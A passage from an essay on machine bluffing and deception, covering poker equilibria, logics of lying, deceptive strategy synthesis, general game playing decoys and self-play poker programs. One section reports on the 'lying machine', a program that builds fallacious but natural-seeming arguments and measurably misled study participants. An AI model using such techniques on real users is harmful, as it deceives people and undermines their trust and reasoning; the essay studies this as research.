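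This model is the clearest counterexample to the argument that fixed rules make a bluff readable. Suppose Sam knows Ruth's rule. When she bets, he knows that her hand is in either the bottom ninth or the top two ninths, but not which, so there is a one in three chance that she is bluffing. With a hand of 0.6, he beats all her bluffs and loses to all her strong hands. If he calls, he wins the four chips in the pot one time in three and loses two chips the other two times, so even knowing the rule, he gains nothing on average.

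### More than one bet size

Real players can usually choose how much to bet, and Norman showed that von Neumann's equilibrium no longer holds with even two bet sizes. Sam has to call the smaller bet fairly often, or Ruth could use it to bluff cheaply with weak hands. But if he calls that often, Ruth can profit by making small bets with middling hands that she would check in von Neumann's equilibrium.

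Newman had already proposed a solution in 1959 for a game in which Ruth may bet any amount. She checks hands between 1/7 and 4/7. Above 4/7, she bets more as her hand gets stronger, and she does the same below 1/7, so her largest bluffs come from the best of her bluffing hands. Each bet size therefore comes from exactly two hands. For example, she makes a pot-sized bet of two chips with either 1/14 or 25/28. This strategy also involves no random choice.

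Norman (2014) rejected Newman's solution in *Sequential Rationality in Continuous No-Limit Poker*, arguing that the two hands behind any bet are equally likely. If so, half of Ruth's pot-sized bets would be bluffs, and Sam should call them with any hand that beats a bluff. In Norman's correction, Ruth plays her weak hands with a mixed strategy. With the hand 1/14, for instance, she bets two chips half the time and spreads her other bets over different amounts. Norman concluded that this fits the ordinary view of bluffing as partly random.

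*Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) casts doubt on this conclusion. Spears solved a game in which Ruth may bet any amount between a minimum and a maximum, and found an equilibrium in which she bluffs without randomising. He pointed out that the weak hand and the strong hand that make the same bet are not equally likely. Any exact bet has a probability of zero, so it makes sense to compare the weak and strong hands that bet roughly that amount. In Newman's solution, about 1.1% of all hands are weak ones that bet between 90% and 110% of the pot, and about 2.2% are strong ones that do so. About a third of these bets are therefore bluffs, as the general formula requires.

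Spears's argument seems stronger. Norman was right that von Neumann's single-size equilibrium fails when bet sizes can vary, but bluffing by a fixed rule can still work in a more complicated form. The disagreement does not affect Ruth's winnings, which average 1/7 of a chip per deal in both Newman's solution and Norman's. It also does not support the argument from predictability, because Sam cannot identify her bluffs in either version.

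### When a player needs chance

The deal can supply all the uncertainty only if there are enough different hands. In Kuhn's game, a bluff must come from the single card 1, so to bluff with it a third of the time, Ruth has to bet it on some occasions and check it on others. If she used any pure strategy, an opponent who knew it could win at least 1/6 of a chip per hand, according to Kuhn's payoffs. So in this game, the argument from predictability is correct about a machine that has no source of chance.

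Krityakierne, Thanatipanonda and Zeilberger (2024), in *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks*, used a computer to study von Neumann's game with a pot-sized bet and finite decks of more than three numbered cards. With four, five or six cards, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. With four cards, for example, the first player always bets the 4 and bets the 1 half the time. With seven cards, a pure strategy works, in which the first player bets the 1, the 6 and the 7 and checks the rest. The 1 is a bluff, so there is one bluffing card for every two strong cards, which is the ratio that a pot-sized bet requires.

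Deduction alone is not enough to play a mixed strategy. A theorem prover could derive from the rules of Kuhn's game that Ruth should bluff one time in three when she holds a 1. But it could not derive from this whether she should bluff on the present hand, because both betting and checking are consistent with the result. The machine also needs a source of chance to choose between them, which can be a very simple component and has nothing to do with psychology. Humans may find this harder, since they are notoriously poor at producing random sequences.

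Byers and Schleifer objected that a computer's random numbers are not really random. A pseudo-random generator uses a fixed procedure to stretch a short random number, called a seed, into a long sequence. Whether the result is good enough depends on how much computing power the opponent has.

The marble game in Poe's story, known to mathematicians as matching pennies, shows the problem in its simplest form. The hider should choose odd or even at random in every round. If the choices come from a generator with a 40-digit binary seed, only about a trillion sequences are possible, and each choice the guesser sees rules out about half of those that remain. After little more than 40 rounds, a guesser with unlimited computing power would probably know the seed and could win every round from then on.

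Hubáček, Naor and Ullman proved a general version of this in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015). If a two-player zero-sum game requires random choices and the players repeat it many times, the true randomness they need grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A short seed is therefore not enough against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Real opponents have limited computing power. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, showed that a short seed is enough for a near-equilibrium against such opponents if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. Hubáček and colleagues showed that if they do not, an efficient program could gain an advantage over any player who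 relied on a short seed.

Byers and Schleifer's objection holds against an imaginary opponent with unlimited computing power, but it matters little against a person at a card table. Poker also gives an opponent less information than matching pennies does, because players often fold without learning whether the bet was a bluff.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that both players know the rules and the chances of the deal. In Basic Endgame, the players must also agree on *P*, the probability that Ruth has the winning hand. Ferguson and Ferguson admit that in a real game it would be "truly remarkable" if both players arrived at the same figure. Their model also leaves out tells, the mannerisms and hesitations by which players unknowingly give away information.

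The two-player results depend on one player's gain being the other's loss. Under that condition, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result. If Ruth plays Kuhn's solution, she wins at least 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, whatever Sam does. With three players there is no such guarantee, because the other two can change their play in ways that hurt her, even by accident.

Bluffing persists, though. In a three-player version of von Neumann's game with a two-chip bet, Krityakierne and colleagues calculated that the first player should bet with roughly the worst 14% and the best 17% of hands. They inferred the form of this solution from games with finite decks and described it as a conjecture.

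Kuhn thought that only the amount of computation required prevented a complete analysis of full poker at the time. Programs have since found near-equilibrium strategies for games much larger than his.

None of these calculations refers to the beliefs of a particular opponent. They include the probability that a bet is a bluff, but that probability comes from the deal and Ruth's strategy, so it is the same for anyone who knows both. Whether a player who follows such a strategy is in some sense tracking beliefs is a separate question.

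Ignoring how the opponent plays can also reduce a player's winnings. Suppose Sam always checks first in Kuhn's game and folds every 2 when Ruth bets. Her equilibrium strategy wins 1/18 of a chip per hand. If she bluffed with every 1, she would win 1/6, three times as much. But to do that safely, she would need to know something about how Sam plays, which Kuhn's solution does not require.

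## Logics of lying and rule-based programs that deceive

The argument from truth is about machines that reason from axioms, so a neural network that bluffed would not refute it. Better evidence comes from formal logics that describe lies, and from programs that work from explicit rules about who can see what.

### A lie as a change of belief

Dynamic epistemic logic is a family of formal languages for describing what people believe and how messages change their beliefs. It represents uncertainty with possible worlds, which are ways things might be, including the way they actually are. A person believes a statement if it is true in every world she considers possible. A message is an update, an operation that turns one arrangement of worlds and beliefs into another.

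In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues use Augustine's definition of lying, from around AD 395. Like the traditional definition, it requires an intention to be believed, and it counts a true statement as a lie if the speaker thinks it is false. Their logic mostly leaves out the intention and treats a lie as a false statement that the listeners take to be true. They note that they could represent the intention by adding a separate relation for each person's preferences.

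In the main example, agent *a* knows that *p* is true and tells *b* and *c* that it is false. Suppose Ruth has looked at a coin under a cup and seen heads. Sam and a third player, Tess, have not seen the coin, but everyone knows that Ruth has. There are two possible worlds, heads and tails, and heads is the actual one. Ruth can tell them apart, but Sam and Tess consider both possible. Ruth now tells Sam and Tess that the coin shows tails.

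A truthful announcement can only take place in a world where the message is true, so the update deletes every world where it is false. If Ruth's message, "the coin shows tails", is modelled this way, the update deletes the heads world. But the coin actually shows heads, so the remaining model no longer contains the actual world and cannot describe what has just happened at the table.

The mistake is to use one event for two different things, namely what Ruth did and what her listeners think she did. The corrected update has an event for each. In one, Ruth speaks while believing that the coin shows heads. In the other, the coin shows tails and she truthfully reports it. Ruth knows which event is taking place, but Sam and Tess are sure that it is the truthful report. The update then pairs every world with every event and keeps the pairs that fit together:

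| World | Event | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| heads | Ruth lies | yes |
| heads | Ruth truthfully reports tails | no, because the report would be false |
| tails | Ruth lies | no, because she would believe tails |
| tails | Ruth truthfully reports tails | yes |

The new actual world is the pair in which the coin shows heads and Ruth lies. There, Sam considers possible only the pairs whose world he considered possible before and whose event he considers possible now. Only the last row qualifies, so Sam believes that the coin shows tails. In that row Ruth also believes tails, so he believes that she is sincere. Tess believes the same things as Sam, while Ruth still believes heads.

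Before the lie, nobody in the model has a false belief, and logicians call such a model S5. After the lie, it is a KD45 model, in which everyone's beliefs are consistent but may be false. The logic itself remains consistent. "Sam believes that the coin shows tails" is a true statement about Sam, and a reasoner can derive it validly from true premises.

### Listeners who resist

The rules for working out the effects of a lie are simple. Write ¡φ for a lie that φ and !φ for a truthful announcement of φ, and let a bracket in front of a formula mean "afterwards, the following holds". Then for any listener *i*,

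[¡φ] B<sub>*i*</sub>ψ ↔ (¬φ → B<sub>*i*</sub> [!φ] ψ).

If φ is false, a lie that φ makes the listener believe ψ exactly when he already believed that ψ would hold after a truthful announcement of φ. To predict the effect of the lie, a program therefore only needs to work out what the listener would conclude from a truthful announcement. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues proved that their axioms are complete, meaning that every statement in this language that holds in all the models they consider can be derived from the axioms.

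The listener in this logic accepts whatever he hears, even if he already believes the opposite. Suppose Sam has peeked under the cup and is certain that the coin shows heads. If Ruth says "tails" and he accepts it, he no longer considers any world possible. In this logic, a person believes a statement if it is true in all the worlds he considers possible, so Sam now believes everything, including contradictions. This happens exactly when the listener already believed the opposite of what he was told.

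In *Dynamics of lying* (2014), van Ditmarsch distinguished three kinds of listener. A credulous listener believes everything he is told, even if that makes his beliefs inconsistent. A sceptical listener accepts a claim only if it is consistent with what he already believes, so Sam would go on believing heads. A belief-revising listener accepts the claim and gives up whatever conflicts with it, so Sam would change his mind to tails. The logic also covers lies about beliefs, such as Ruth lying to Sam about what Tess thinks.

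A deceiver has to choose a lie that suits the listener. Fowler and colleagues, whose reasoner guards a laboratory by pretending to have lost the key, assumed a sceptical victim because they thought credulous ones hardly worth studying. Their method rejects any lie that would contradict the victim's beliefs or fail to make the victim act as the deceiver wants. If the thief believes the robot about the key but still refuses to leave, they count the strategy as a failure. Ruth's bluff likewise fails if Sam believes she has the kings but calls anyway.

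### Liar's Dice

None of these listeners quite fits a player in a bluffing game, who knows that the other side has a reason to lie. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues studied this situation in a version of Liar's Dice played with a coin. Ruth bets on heads and Sam on tails, and each puts in one euro. Ruth tosses the coin, looks at it privately and announces a result. If she says "tails", she loses her euro. If she says "heads", she adds another euro. Sam can then pass, which gives her the stakes, or add a euro and challenge. After a challenge they look at the coin, and the winner takes everything.

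Ruth should always say "heads" when she sees heads. These are her average winnings in euros for the two strategies that do so:

| Ruth's strategy | Sam always passes | Sam always challenges |
|---|---|---|
| always say "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| always tell the truth | 0 | 1/2 |

In equilibrium, Ruth lies one time in three when she gets tails, and Sam challenges two times in three. Ruth wins a third of a euro per round on average. The game is a case of the Fergusons' Basic Endgame with a bet of half the pot, so a quarter of her "heads" announcements are lies.

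According to the paper, Ruth averages 1/6 of a euro if she is always honest while Sam keeps to his equilibrium strategy, but the paper's own payoffs give 1/3, the same as when she lies at the right rate. Honesty lowers her average only once Sam notices it, because he can then pass every time and she breaks even. If Ruth could not look at the coin, she could not lie. She would always say "heads", Sam would always challenge, and the game would be pure chance.

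The team programmed the game in DEMO, a model checker, to follow the players' beliefs. A model checker is a program that tests whether a formula is true in a given model. Each step of the game updates the model. Tossing the coin creates a heads world and a tails world that neither player can tell apart. Ruth can distinguish them once she looks at the coin, and a challenge reveals it to both players. The program also tracks the players' money, starting with five euros each. When the coin lands tails and Ruth says "heads", Sam can pass or challenge. If he passes, she ends with six euros and he ends with four, and he never learns how the coin landed. If he challenges, she ends with three and he ends with seven.

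The announcement changes only the stakes. The team gave it no effect on Sam's beliefs, because he knows that Ruth may well be bluffing. They then used DEMO to confirm that after either announcement Sam does not know how the coin fell, and knows that he does not know. The model remains an S5 model, in which no one holds false beliefs. The team concluded that no one is really misled in Liar's Dice.

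DEMO found no false beliefs because the programmers had decided beforehand that the announcement would not change any beliefs, which weakens that conclusion. The conclusion also fits badly with the equilibrium, in which Sam should lower his probability of tails from one half to a quarter when Ruth says "heads". If the coin shows tails, her lie has moved him further from the truth, whereas saying "tails" would have made him certain of it, so she has deceived him by Sobel's definition.

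Van Ditmarsch and colleagues accept that a logic of plain belief and disbelief is too crude here, and they suggest adding probabilities. Even then, they write, how to derive the equilibrium using logic would remain an open problem. Their system can trace what happens after a bluff, but a person has to decide when Ruth should bluff.

### Planning around an opponent's ignorance

A program can also work out for itself when deception would help it. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2021) studies games in which one player tries to reach a goal position and the other tries to prevent it. Both players see every position and every move, but one has actions that the other does not know exist. When she uses one, he learns that she has it and may infer others. If he sees her jump five stairs, for example, he can conclude that she can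 also jump three or four.

Their worked example has four positions. Suppose Ruth is trying to reach the goal and it is Sam's turn. One of his moves leads to a position from which Ruth can reach the goal at once, but only with a secret action. His other move keeps her away from that position. If Sam knew about the secret action, he would always choose the safe move and Ruth would never win. Since he doesn't know, he thinks she can't reach the goal, so both moves look safe to him. Ruth could also use the secret action in other positions, but it would not win the game there. Her deceptive strategy is to save it for the winning position, because using it earlier would warn Sam.

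Whether this counts as an advantage depends on what Ruth requires of a winning strategy. Kulkarni and Fu proved that if she must be certain of winning within a finite number of moves, deception never helps, because she could win without it from any position where she can win with it. If she only needs to win with probability one, deception sometimes adds winning positions. In the example, if Sam keeps choosing at random between two moves that look equally safe, the probability that he avoids the dangerous one forever is zero, but no fixed number of turns guarantees that he will choose it.

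The same approach works when the goal is a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A program can therefore start from a logical specification and compute a plan that relies on the opponent's mistaken beliefs about the game. But it must be told in advance what those beliefs are and how he will revise them. The plan is also the reverse of a bluff, because Ruth looks weaker than she is.

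### Playing from the rules alone

General game playing is the attempt to build programs that can play any game once they receive its rules. The rules of games with hidden information come in a logical language called GDL-II, which resembles the programming language Prolog. One line in the rules of a game called Exploding Bomb reads:

`sees(agent,C) :- does(agent,ask), true(armed(C)).`

It means that the agent sees the colour C if it asks and the bomb is armed with the wire of that colour. Similar lines define the legal moves, their effects and the final scores, but the rules contain no advice on how to play.

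In Exploding Bomb, chance picks a red or a blue wire to arm the bomb. The agent scores 100 points for cutting the right wire, and it can first give up 10 points to ask which one it is. Asking guarantees a score of 90, while guessing averages 50. A program called HyperPlay still did not ask. It generated complete game states that fitted everything it had seen, then judged each move as though those states were fully known. The wire was red in one state and blue in another, but within each state the colour was already known, so asking seemed to have no value.

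Schofield and Thielscher corrected this with HyperPlay-II, in *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing to Incomplete-Information Models*. For each imagined state, the program replays the game from the beginning as though that state were the true one. Each simulated player chooses its moves using only the observations it would really have received. HyperPlay had valued asking at about 45 points and waiting at about 50. HyperPlay-II valued asking at 90 and waiting at 50, so it asked.

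Because the simulated opponents are also limited to what they could have seen, the program can put a value on withholding information from them. The researchers tested this in Spy vs. Spy, in which a player arms a bomb and decides whether to tell the opponent which wire to cut. A player who doesn't tell loses 20 points. HyperPlay estimated about 60 points for telling and 40 for hiding, so it always told. HyperPlay-II estimated 20 for telling and about 40 for hiding, so it withheld the information.

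In a third game, Banker and Thief, a player can do something closer to bluffing. A banker divides $100, in ten-dollar notes, between his own bank, which has a faulty alarm, and another bank. The thief can see how much each bank holds but not which alarm is faulty, and he succeeds only if he robs the bank with the faulty alarm. The banker scores whatever remains in his own bank. HyperPlay put all $100 in its own bank and lost it. With enough computing time, HyperPlay-II put $40 in its own bank and $60 in the other, on the assumption that a greedy thief would go for the larger sum.

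The $60 is a decoy. It attracts the thief to a bank he cannot rob, and the banker profits from his mistake, which makes it behavioural deception. Nobody had written a rule telling the program to use decoys. However, HyperPlay-II only partly fits the definition of a logic-based program, because it uses logical inference to work out which moves are legal and who sees what, but evaluates the moves by simulating many games.

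### A decoy that is too easy to read

Chitizadeh and Thielscher, in *Iterative Tree Search in General Game Playing with Incomplete Information*, later showed that the decoy was not the best play. HyperPlay-II produces only pure strategies and does not model its opponents properly. In Banker and Thief, it assumes that the thief is greedy. A thief who expected this would rob the bank with $40 instead, and would succeed every time against a program that always divided the money the same way.

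The banker could vary which bank receives the larger sum, but a $40/$60 split would still be slightly worse for him than an equal one. The thief can respond by robbing the $60 bank three times in five. The banker then keeps an average of $24, whether his own bank holds $40 ($40 × 3/5) or $60 ($60 × 2/5). If he puts $50 in each bank, the amounts give the thief no clue, and the banker keeps $50 half the time, an average of $25.

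The equilibrium average improves by only a dollar, but the best kind of move changes. The even split hides the faulty bank without suggesting that it is somewhere else. A fixed decoy does well against a thief who falls for it but leaves the banker with nothing against one who has seen through it, and HyperPlay-II could not determine which kind of thief it faced.

HyperPlay-II also shared information too early. In an extended bomb game, a player can tell a partner which wire to cut immediately and lose 20 points, or wait one turn and lose only 10. The program told its partner immediately because it did not account for the later opportunity.

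Chitizadeh and Thielscher's replacement, Iterative Tree Search, plays the game against itself many times and repeatedly adjusts its strategy towards the best reply to past play. They tried it on a version with four banks, one of them faulty. After a million rounds of adjustment, its strategy put $50 in the faulty bank and $50 in a safe one about 94% of the time, varying which safe bank it used. This is the pattern their analysis recommends. The method starts from the same kind of logical rules as HyperPlay-II and can produce mixed strategies, but it did not perform well in larger games such as poker.

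### Poker from hand-written rules and from descriptions

Some of the first serious poker programs were knowledge-based, meaning that their programmers tried to write down what a good player knows. A rule-based program like this can bluff if it has a rule for betting a worthless hand. Like Ruth's friend with the instruction card, it doesn't need to represent anything about the opponent's beliefs, and the programmer, rather than the program, saw that the bet would be useful.

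*Studies in machine cognition using the game of poker*, a progress report on Findler's research, was about how people solve problems, learn, and make decisions under uncertainty and risk. Winning was not always the main purpose of such work, and a program that made human mistakes when bluffing could be more useful for studying people than one that bluffed well.

In *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, Koller and Pfeffer found it surprising that none of the AI papers on games like poker and bridge used randomised strategies. They argued that programs are especially vulnerable to opponents who study them, because the code is sometimes available and because intensive testing reveals the strategy of a program that always plays the same way. They in effect accepted the argument from predictability for the programs of the day, then used randomised strategies to remove the predictability.

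The Gala system starts with a description of a game in a language based on Prolog. The statement `choose` lists a player's possible moves, `reveal` gives a player information, and `outcome` gives the result. In blind tic-tac-toe, for example, each player may write either an X or an O, and the opponent learns which square was filled but not which mark was used. The whole description takes about a dozen lines, and the mark stays hidden because the `reveal` statement includes only the square.

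Gala uses the description to build a tree of everything that could happen in the game. It groups the positions that a player cannot tell apart, since the player's strategy must be the same in all of them. It then calculates an optimal mixed strategy and either shows the user how often to make each move or plays the game itself.

Earlier methods for that calculation had to list every pure strategy. Kuhn's three-card game has fewer than a hundred, but with 13 cards the same rules would give about 1.6 million for the first player and 67 million for the second, even though a hand could end in only 780 ways. Gala uses the sequence form, which Koller had developed with Megiddo and von Stengel. It describes a strategy through the sequences of moves that can occur in play, so it grows only in proportion to the game tree.

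Koller and Pfeffer used Kuhn's game as their example of a game tree with hidden information. Any program that solves the game correctly must have the second player bluff with the 1 a third of the time. The game's description would specify only who sees which card and who wins which chips, so bluffing would first appear in the solution.

Gala uses logic only to set up the problem, and the bluff comes from numerical optimisation. The narrow claim still fails, because the calculation relies on ordinary arithmetic, which can be expressed in axioms. A theorem prover could derive the same bluffing rate, though it would probably take much longer.

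Size was a more serious limitation. *The Gala System*, an account of the program in a survey of computer poker, reports that it could solve only vastly simplified forms of two-player poker because the game trees became too large. By 1997, Koller and Pfeffer had solved poker games with up to 140,000 nodes (the points in the tree at which something happens), but full poker was still far too large to solve.

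### The lying machine

Gala deceives without any description of how people think. The lying machine, a logic-based program that Clark first presented in 2010, takes nearly the opposite approach. It is designed to persuade people of things whether or not they are true. Clark and Bringsjord (2024) explain in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* that it keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about what its audience believes.

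A user gives the machine a goal such as "persuade the audience of X". The machine first uses valid reasoning to work out whether X follows from its own beliefs or conflicts with them. It then works out what the audience ought to conclude from the beliefs it attributes to them, and what they will probably conclude. To predict the probable conclusion, it uses mental models theory, a psychological account of how people reason. According to this theory, people imagine a few situations in which the premises would be true but often leave something out, which leads to predictable mistakes.

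One such mistake involves a hand of cards. Suppose someone is told that exactly one of these statements is true:

- If there is a king in the hand, then there is an ace.
- If there isn't a king in the hand, then there is an ace.

The hand cannot contain an ace, although nearly everyone concludes that it does, and in some studies every participant did. One of the two statements must be false, and an "if" statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The second part of both statements is "there is an ace", so there is no ace.

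The lying machine builds mistakes like this into longer arguments. It maps the possible steps from the audience's beliefs to the target conclusion and scores each step by how hard people find it. It then uses the route with the lowest total score, even if that route includes an invalid step that people find natural. The machine may have information showing that the conclusion is false and that the argument does not support it.

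Clark tested the arguments on people in two experiments. In the first, one group solved short reasoning problems unaided. A second group judged hand-written arguments that violated both logic and mental models theory, and a third group judged the machine's arguments. Valid reasoning and mental models theory led to the same answer on half of the problems and to different answers on the rest, where the machine's arguments supported the wrong answer.

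Clark measured how much less accurate people were on the problems where the two answers differed. The gap was 22.2 percentage points for people working alone, 32.1 points for those who judged the hand-written arguments, and 68.3 points for those who judged the machine's arguments. This last group did not do significantly better than the others on the easier problems, so most of the difference came from the problems where the machine misled them. They were also very confident, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

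In the second experiment, people saw two opposing arguments for each problem and chose between them. They tended to prefer the machine's fallacy to a valid argument, and the gap in accuracy was 54.8 points. This result needs some caution because, for every problem, the machine wrote the argument that fitted people's natural reasoning and a person wrote the other. Participants may have preferred something about the machine's style as well as the fallacy. The first experiment is better evidence because it included people who saw no argument.

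The results show that a program can reason explicitly about its audience's beliefs to mislead real people. They are weaker evidence about bluffing, because the participants were judging puzzles, not facing an opponent who stood to gain from fooling them. Clark (2011), in *Mendacity and deception*, describes the machine as deliberately abusing common ground, the shared understanding of context and conventions that lets people expect sincerity. Players in a game like Liar's Dice don't expect sincerity. The machine also doesn't decide whether a lie is worthwhile, since the user has already told it what to make people believe.

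### Representing a lie, choosing one and winning with it

To represent a lie, a program needs a language that distinguishes the speaker's beliefs from the listener's. Dynamic epistemic logic provides one, and DEMO can check its consequences automatically, but neither gives a program a reason to prefer a lie to the truth. Choosing to lie also requires a goal and some prediction of how the listener will respond. Fowler and colleagues' reasoner has both, and so does HyperPlay-II, which found its decoy using rules that did not mention deception. These systems refute the premise that a logical machine can put forward only what it accepts as true.

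Winning with a lie is harder, because the opponent may be working out a response. HyperPlay-II chose a decoy that a slightly more suspicious thief would defeat. Gala has the best guarantee of these systems, since its strategy for a two-player game like Kuhn's cannot be exploited even by an opponent who knows it. But it has no symbol for a lie and no theory of how an opponent might be fooled. A program therefore doesn't need to represent its bluffs as deceptive to bluff well, and representing deception in detail may not make it hard to beat.

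Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has far more positions than Gala could store, and no-limit hold'em has even more. To bluff in games this large, programs had to find their strategies without solving the whole game tree exactly.

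## Programs that arrived at bluffing through self-play

Two-player limit hold'em has nearly 10<sup>18</sup> possible states, far too many for Gala. The programs that mastered it began with the rules and an arbitrary strategy. They played against copies of themselves, often billions of times, and shifted towards the moves that would have earned more. They came to bluff without being programmed to, because betting a worthless hand against an opponent who sometimes folds can earn more than giving it up.

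### Regret matching

Many of these programs rely on regret matching, a method that Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. Regret here is the amount by which another move would have done better than the one the player made, if the opponent had acted the same way. Neller and Lanctot's *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2013) explains the method with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round.

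Suppose Ruth plays rock and Sam plays paper, so she loses a dollar. Paper would have tied, which is one dollar better. Scissors would have won a dollar, which is two dollars better. Her regrets are therefore 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, she chooses each move with a probability proportional to its total regret so far, so she plays paper one time in three and scissors two times in three. Suppose the draw gives her scissors and Sam plays rock:

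| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrets from round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probabilities for round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regrets from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regrets | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Probabilities for round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A move with a negative total gets a probability of zero, and if no total is positive, she chooses among all the moves at random.

Ruth's strategy for any one round can be poor. If Sam knew her method, he could do the same sums, see that she now favours paper, and play scissors. But if both players use regret matching, each player's average strategy over all the rounds approaches equilibrium, which in this game means playing each move a third of the time.

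To see why, suppose Ruth has won an average of *v* per round over many rounds, so Sam has lost *v*. A player's average regret is how much more per round the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Suppose each player's average regret is at most a small number ε.

- Ruth could not have averaged more than *v* + ε with any single strategy. A strategy earns the same on average against all of Sam's past strategies as it does against their average. So nobody can win more than *v* + ε per round from Sam's average strategy.
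- Sam could not have held Ruth below *v* − ε with any single strategy. So Ruth's average strategy wins at least *v* − ε per round against anyone.

If they now play their average strategies against each other, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues state this as a theorem in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Regret matching guarantees that ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since the players need a hundred times as many rounds to cut the guaranteed limit to a tenth.

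The argument works only because Sam's losses equal Ruth's gains. It does not carry over to a table of six players.

### Hidden cards

A poker player makes several decisions in a hand and doesn't know which position she is in. Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, in 2007 to handle this. CFR keeps separate regret totals for each information set, a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. In Kuhn's three-card game, "Ruth has the 1 and Sam has checked" is an information set with two positions, because Sam may have the 2 or the 3. The whole game has 12 information sets.

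The first step of the calculation shows how a bluff arises. The program has no regrets recorded yet, so it gives every move a probability of one half. Suppose Ruth has the 1 and Sam has checked. If she checks, she loses 1 chip. If she bets, Sam folds half the time and she wins 1, and he calls half the time and she loses 2, for an average loss of 1/2. Since she currently bets half the time and checks half the time, she loses 3/4 on average. Her regret is therefore +1/4 for betting and −1/4 for checking.

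CFR then multiplies these regrets by the probability that the deal and Sam's moves lead to this information set. Ruth gets the 1 a third of the time and Sam checks half the time, so the multiplier is 1/6 and the totals become +1/24 and −1/24. Only betting has a positive total, so the next time the program plays this hand, it bets every time.

After one pass through the rules, the program has started to bluff, but far too often, because the copy playing Sam still folds half of its winning hands. That copy also accumulates regret for folding a 2 or a 3 to a bet, because doing so loses chips. It therefore calls more often, and bluffing stops being profitable. The two copies keep adjusting to each other, and Ruth's average bluffing rate approaches one in three, the only rate that Kuhn's solution allows.

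The multiplier leaves out Ruth's own moves. If it included them, a program that had stopped entering a position would learn nothing more about how to play there. The regret is called "counterfactual" because the calculation treats Ruth as though she had tried to reach the information set. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret never exceeds the sum of the positive regrets at all the information sets. A program can therefore improve each decision separately and still approach equilibrium in the whole game.

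Limit hold'em was still too big, with about 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> information sets. The Alberta team reduced the number to about 57 million by grouping similar hands, then ran two billion rounds of CFR on four processors in less than 14 days. They measured the resulting strategy by its exploitability, the amount an opponent who responded perfectly could win from it beyond the value of the game. In the simplified game this was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The figure did not cover opponents who could exploit the grouping itself, because calculating that was impractical.

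### The match record

The table gives results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two bets players must make before seeing their cards, and in limit hold'em it equals the small bet.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | 2 professionals | 3,990 | lost by about 10 | no significant difference |
| Cepheus, 2015 | none (calculation) | – | can lose at most about 1 | – |
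| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | won by 492 | over 4 standard errors from zero |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 professionals | 120,000 | won by 147 | *p* = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 13 professionals, 5 at a time | 10,000 | won by 48 | standard error of 25 |

Polaris, another University of Alberta program, played limit hold'em in Vancouver against the professionals Ali Eslami and Phil Laak. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt the same cards in two rooms with the seats reversed, so that if Laak had the better hands in one room, Polaris had them in the other. According to *Stage set for a rematch as Polaris falls to poker professionals* (2007), the score was level after three of the four sessions, and the humans won the last one.

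They finished $395 ahead, according to the results page of the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*. That was about ten cents a hand at a table where the small bet was $10. Zinkevich and colleagues calculated that a player with an edge of that size would need more than a million hands to be 95% sure of coming out ahead. Duplicate dealing reduces that number, but 3,990 hands were still far too few to show who was better. In a rematch in Las Vegas the next year, a stronger Polaris beat a team of six professionals with three wins, two losses and a tie, finishing 195 big blinds ahead over 6,000 hands.

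Cepheus was another program from Alberta. In 2015 its makers announced that they had "essentially weakly solved" two-player limit hold'em, after more than two months of computing on almost 5,000 processor cores. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it on average, or about a cent at Laak's table, which is too little to detect in a lifetime of full-time play. This result did not depend on a match, and it is stronger than a victory over particular people because it covers every possible opponent, including one who has studied Cepheus's whole strategy.

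Almost no exploitability, unlike a match score, shows that a program bluffs at close to the right rates, because bluffing too little or too much loses chips in limit hold'em, as it does in Kuhn's game.

No-limit hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> possible situations, too many to store, so DeepStack and Libratus worked out parts of their strategies during the hand. Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus with Noam Brown, told Communications of the ACM that a program cannot solve one situation in isolation, because the right play depends on what it should do in others. Whether Ruth should bluff with a missed flush, for example, depends on how many strong hands she would bet the same way.

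DeepStack's margin was very large, but only 11 of its 33 opponents finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play. Libratus's result is more convincing because its opponents specialised in the two-player game and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Pluribus played at tables of six, where the two-player guarantee does not apply, so the case for it rests on its match results. Its margin was slightly less than two standard errors, which is respectable evidence but much weaker than Libratus's.

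Jason Les, a professional who played against both Libratus and Pluribus, said Pluribus bluffed more efficiently than most humans. Darren Elias, another professional, thought its main strength was mixing its moves randomly and consistently, which people try to do but mostly can't. Sandholm called bluffing a "mathematical phenomenon" that emerges automatically from the algorithms. Michael Bowling, who led the work on Cepheus, admitted that bluffing "feels deeply psychological", but said that the most successful no-limit programs did not explicitly model their opponents.

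### Looking for the bluffs themselves

Match results measure total winnings, only some of which come from bluffing. Two small studies examined the bluffs directly, but both are less conclusive than they first appear.

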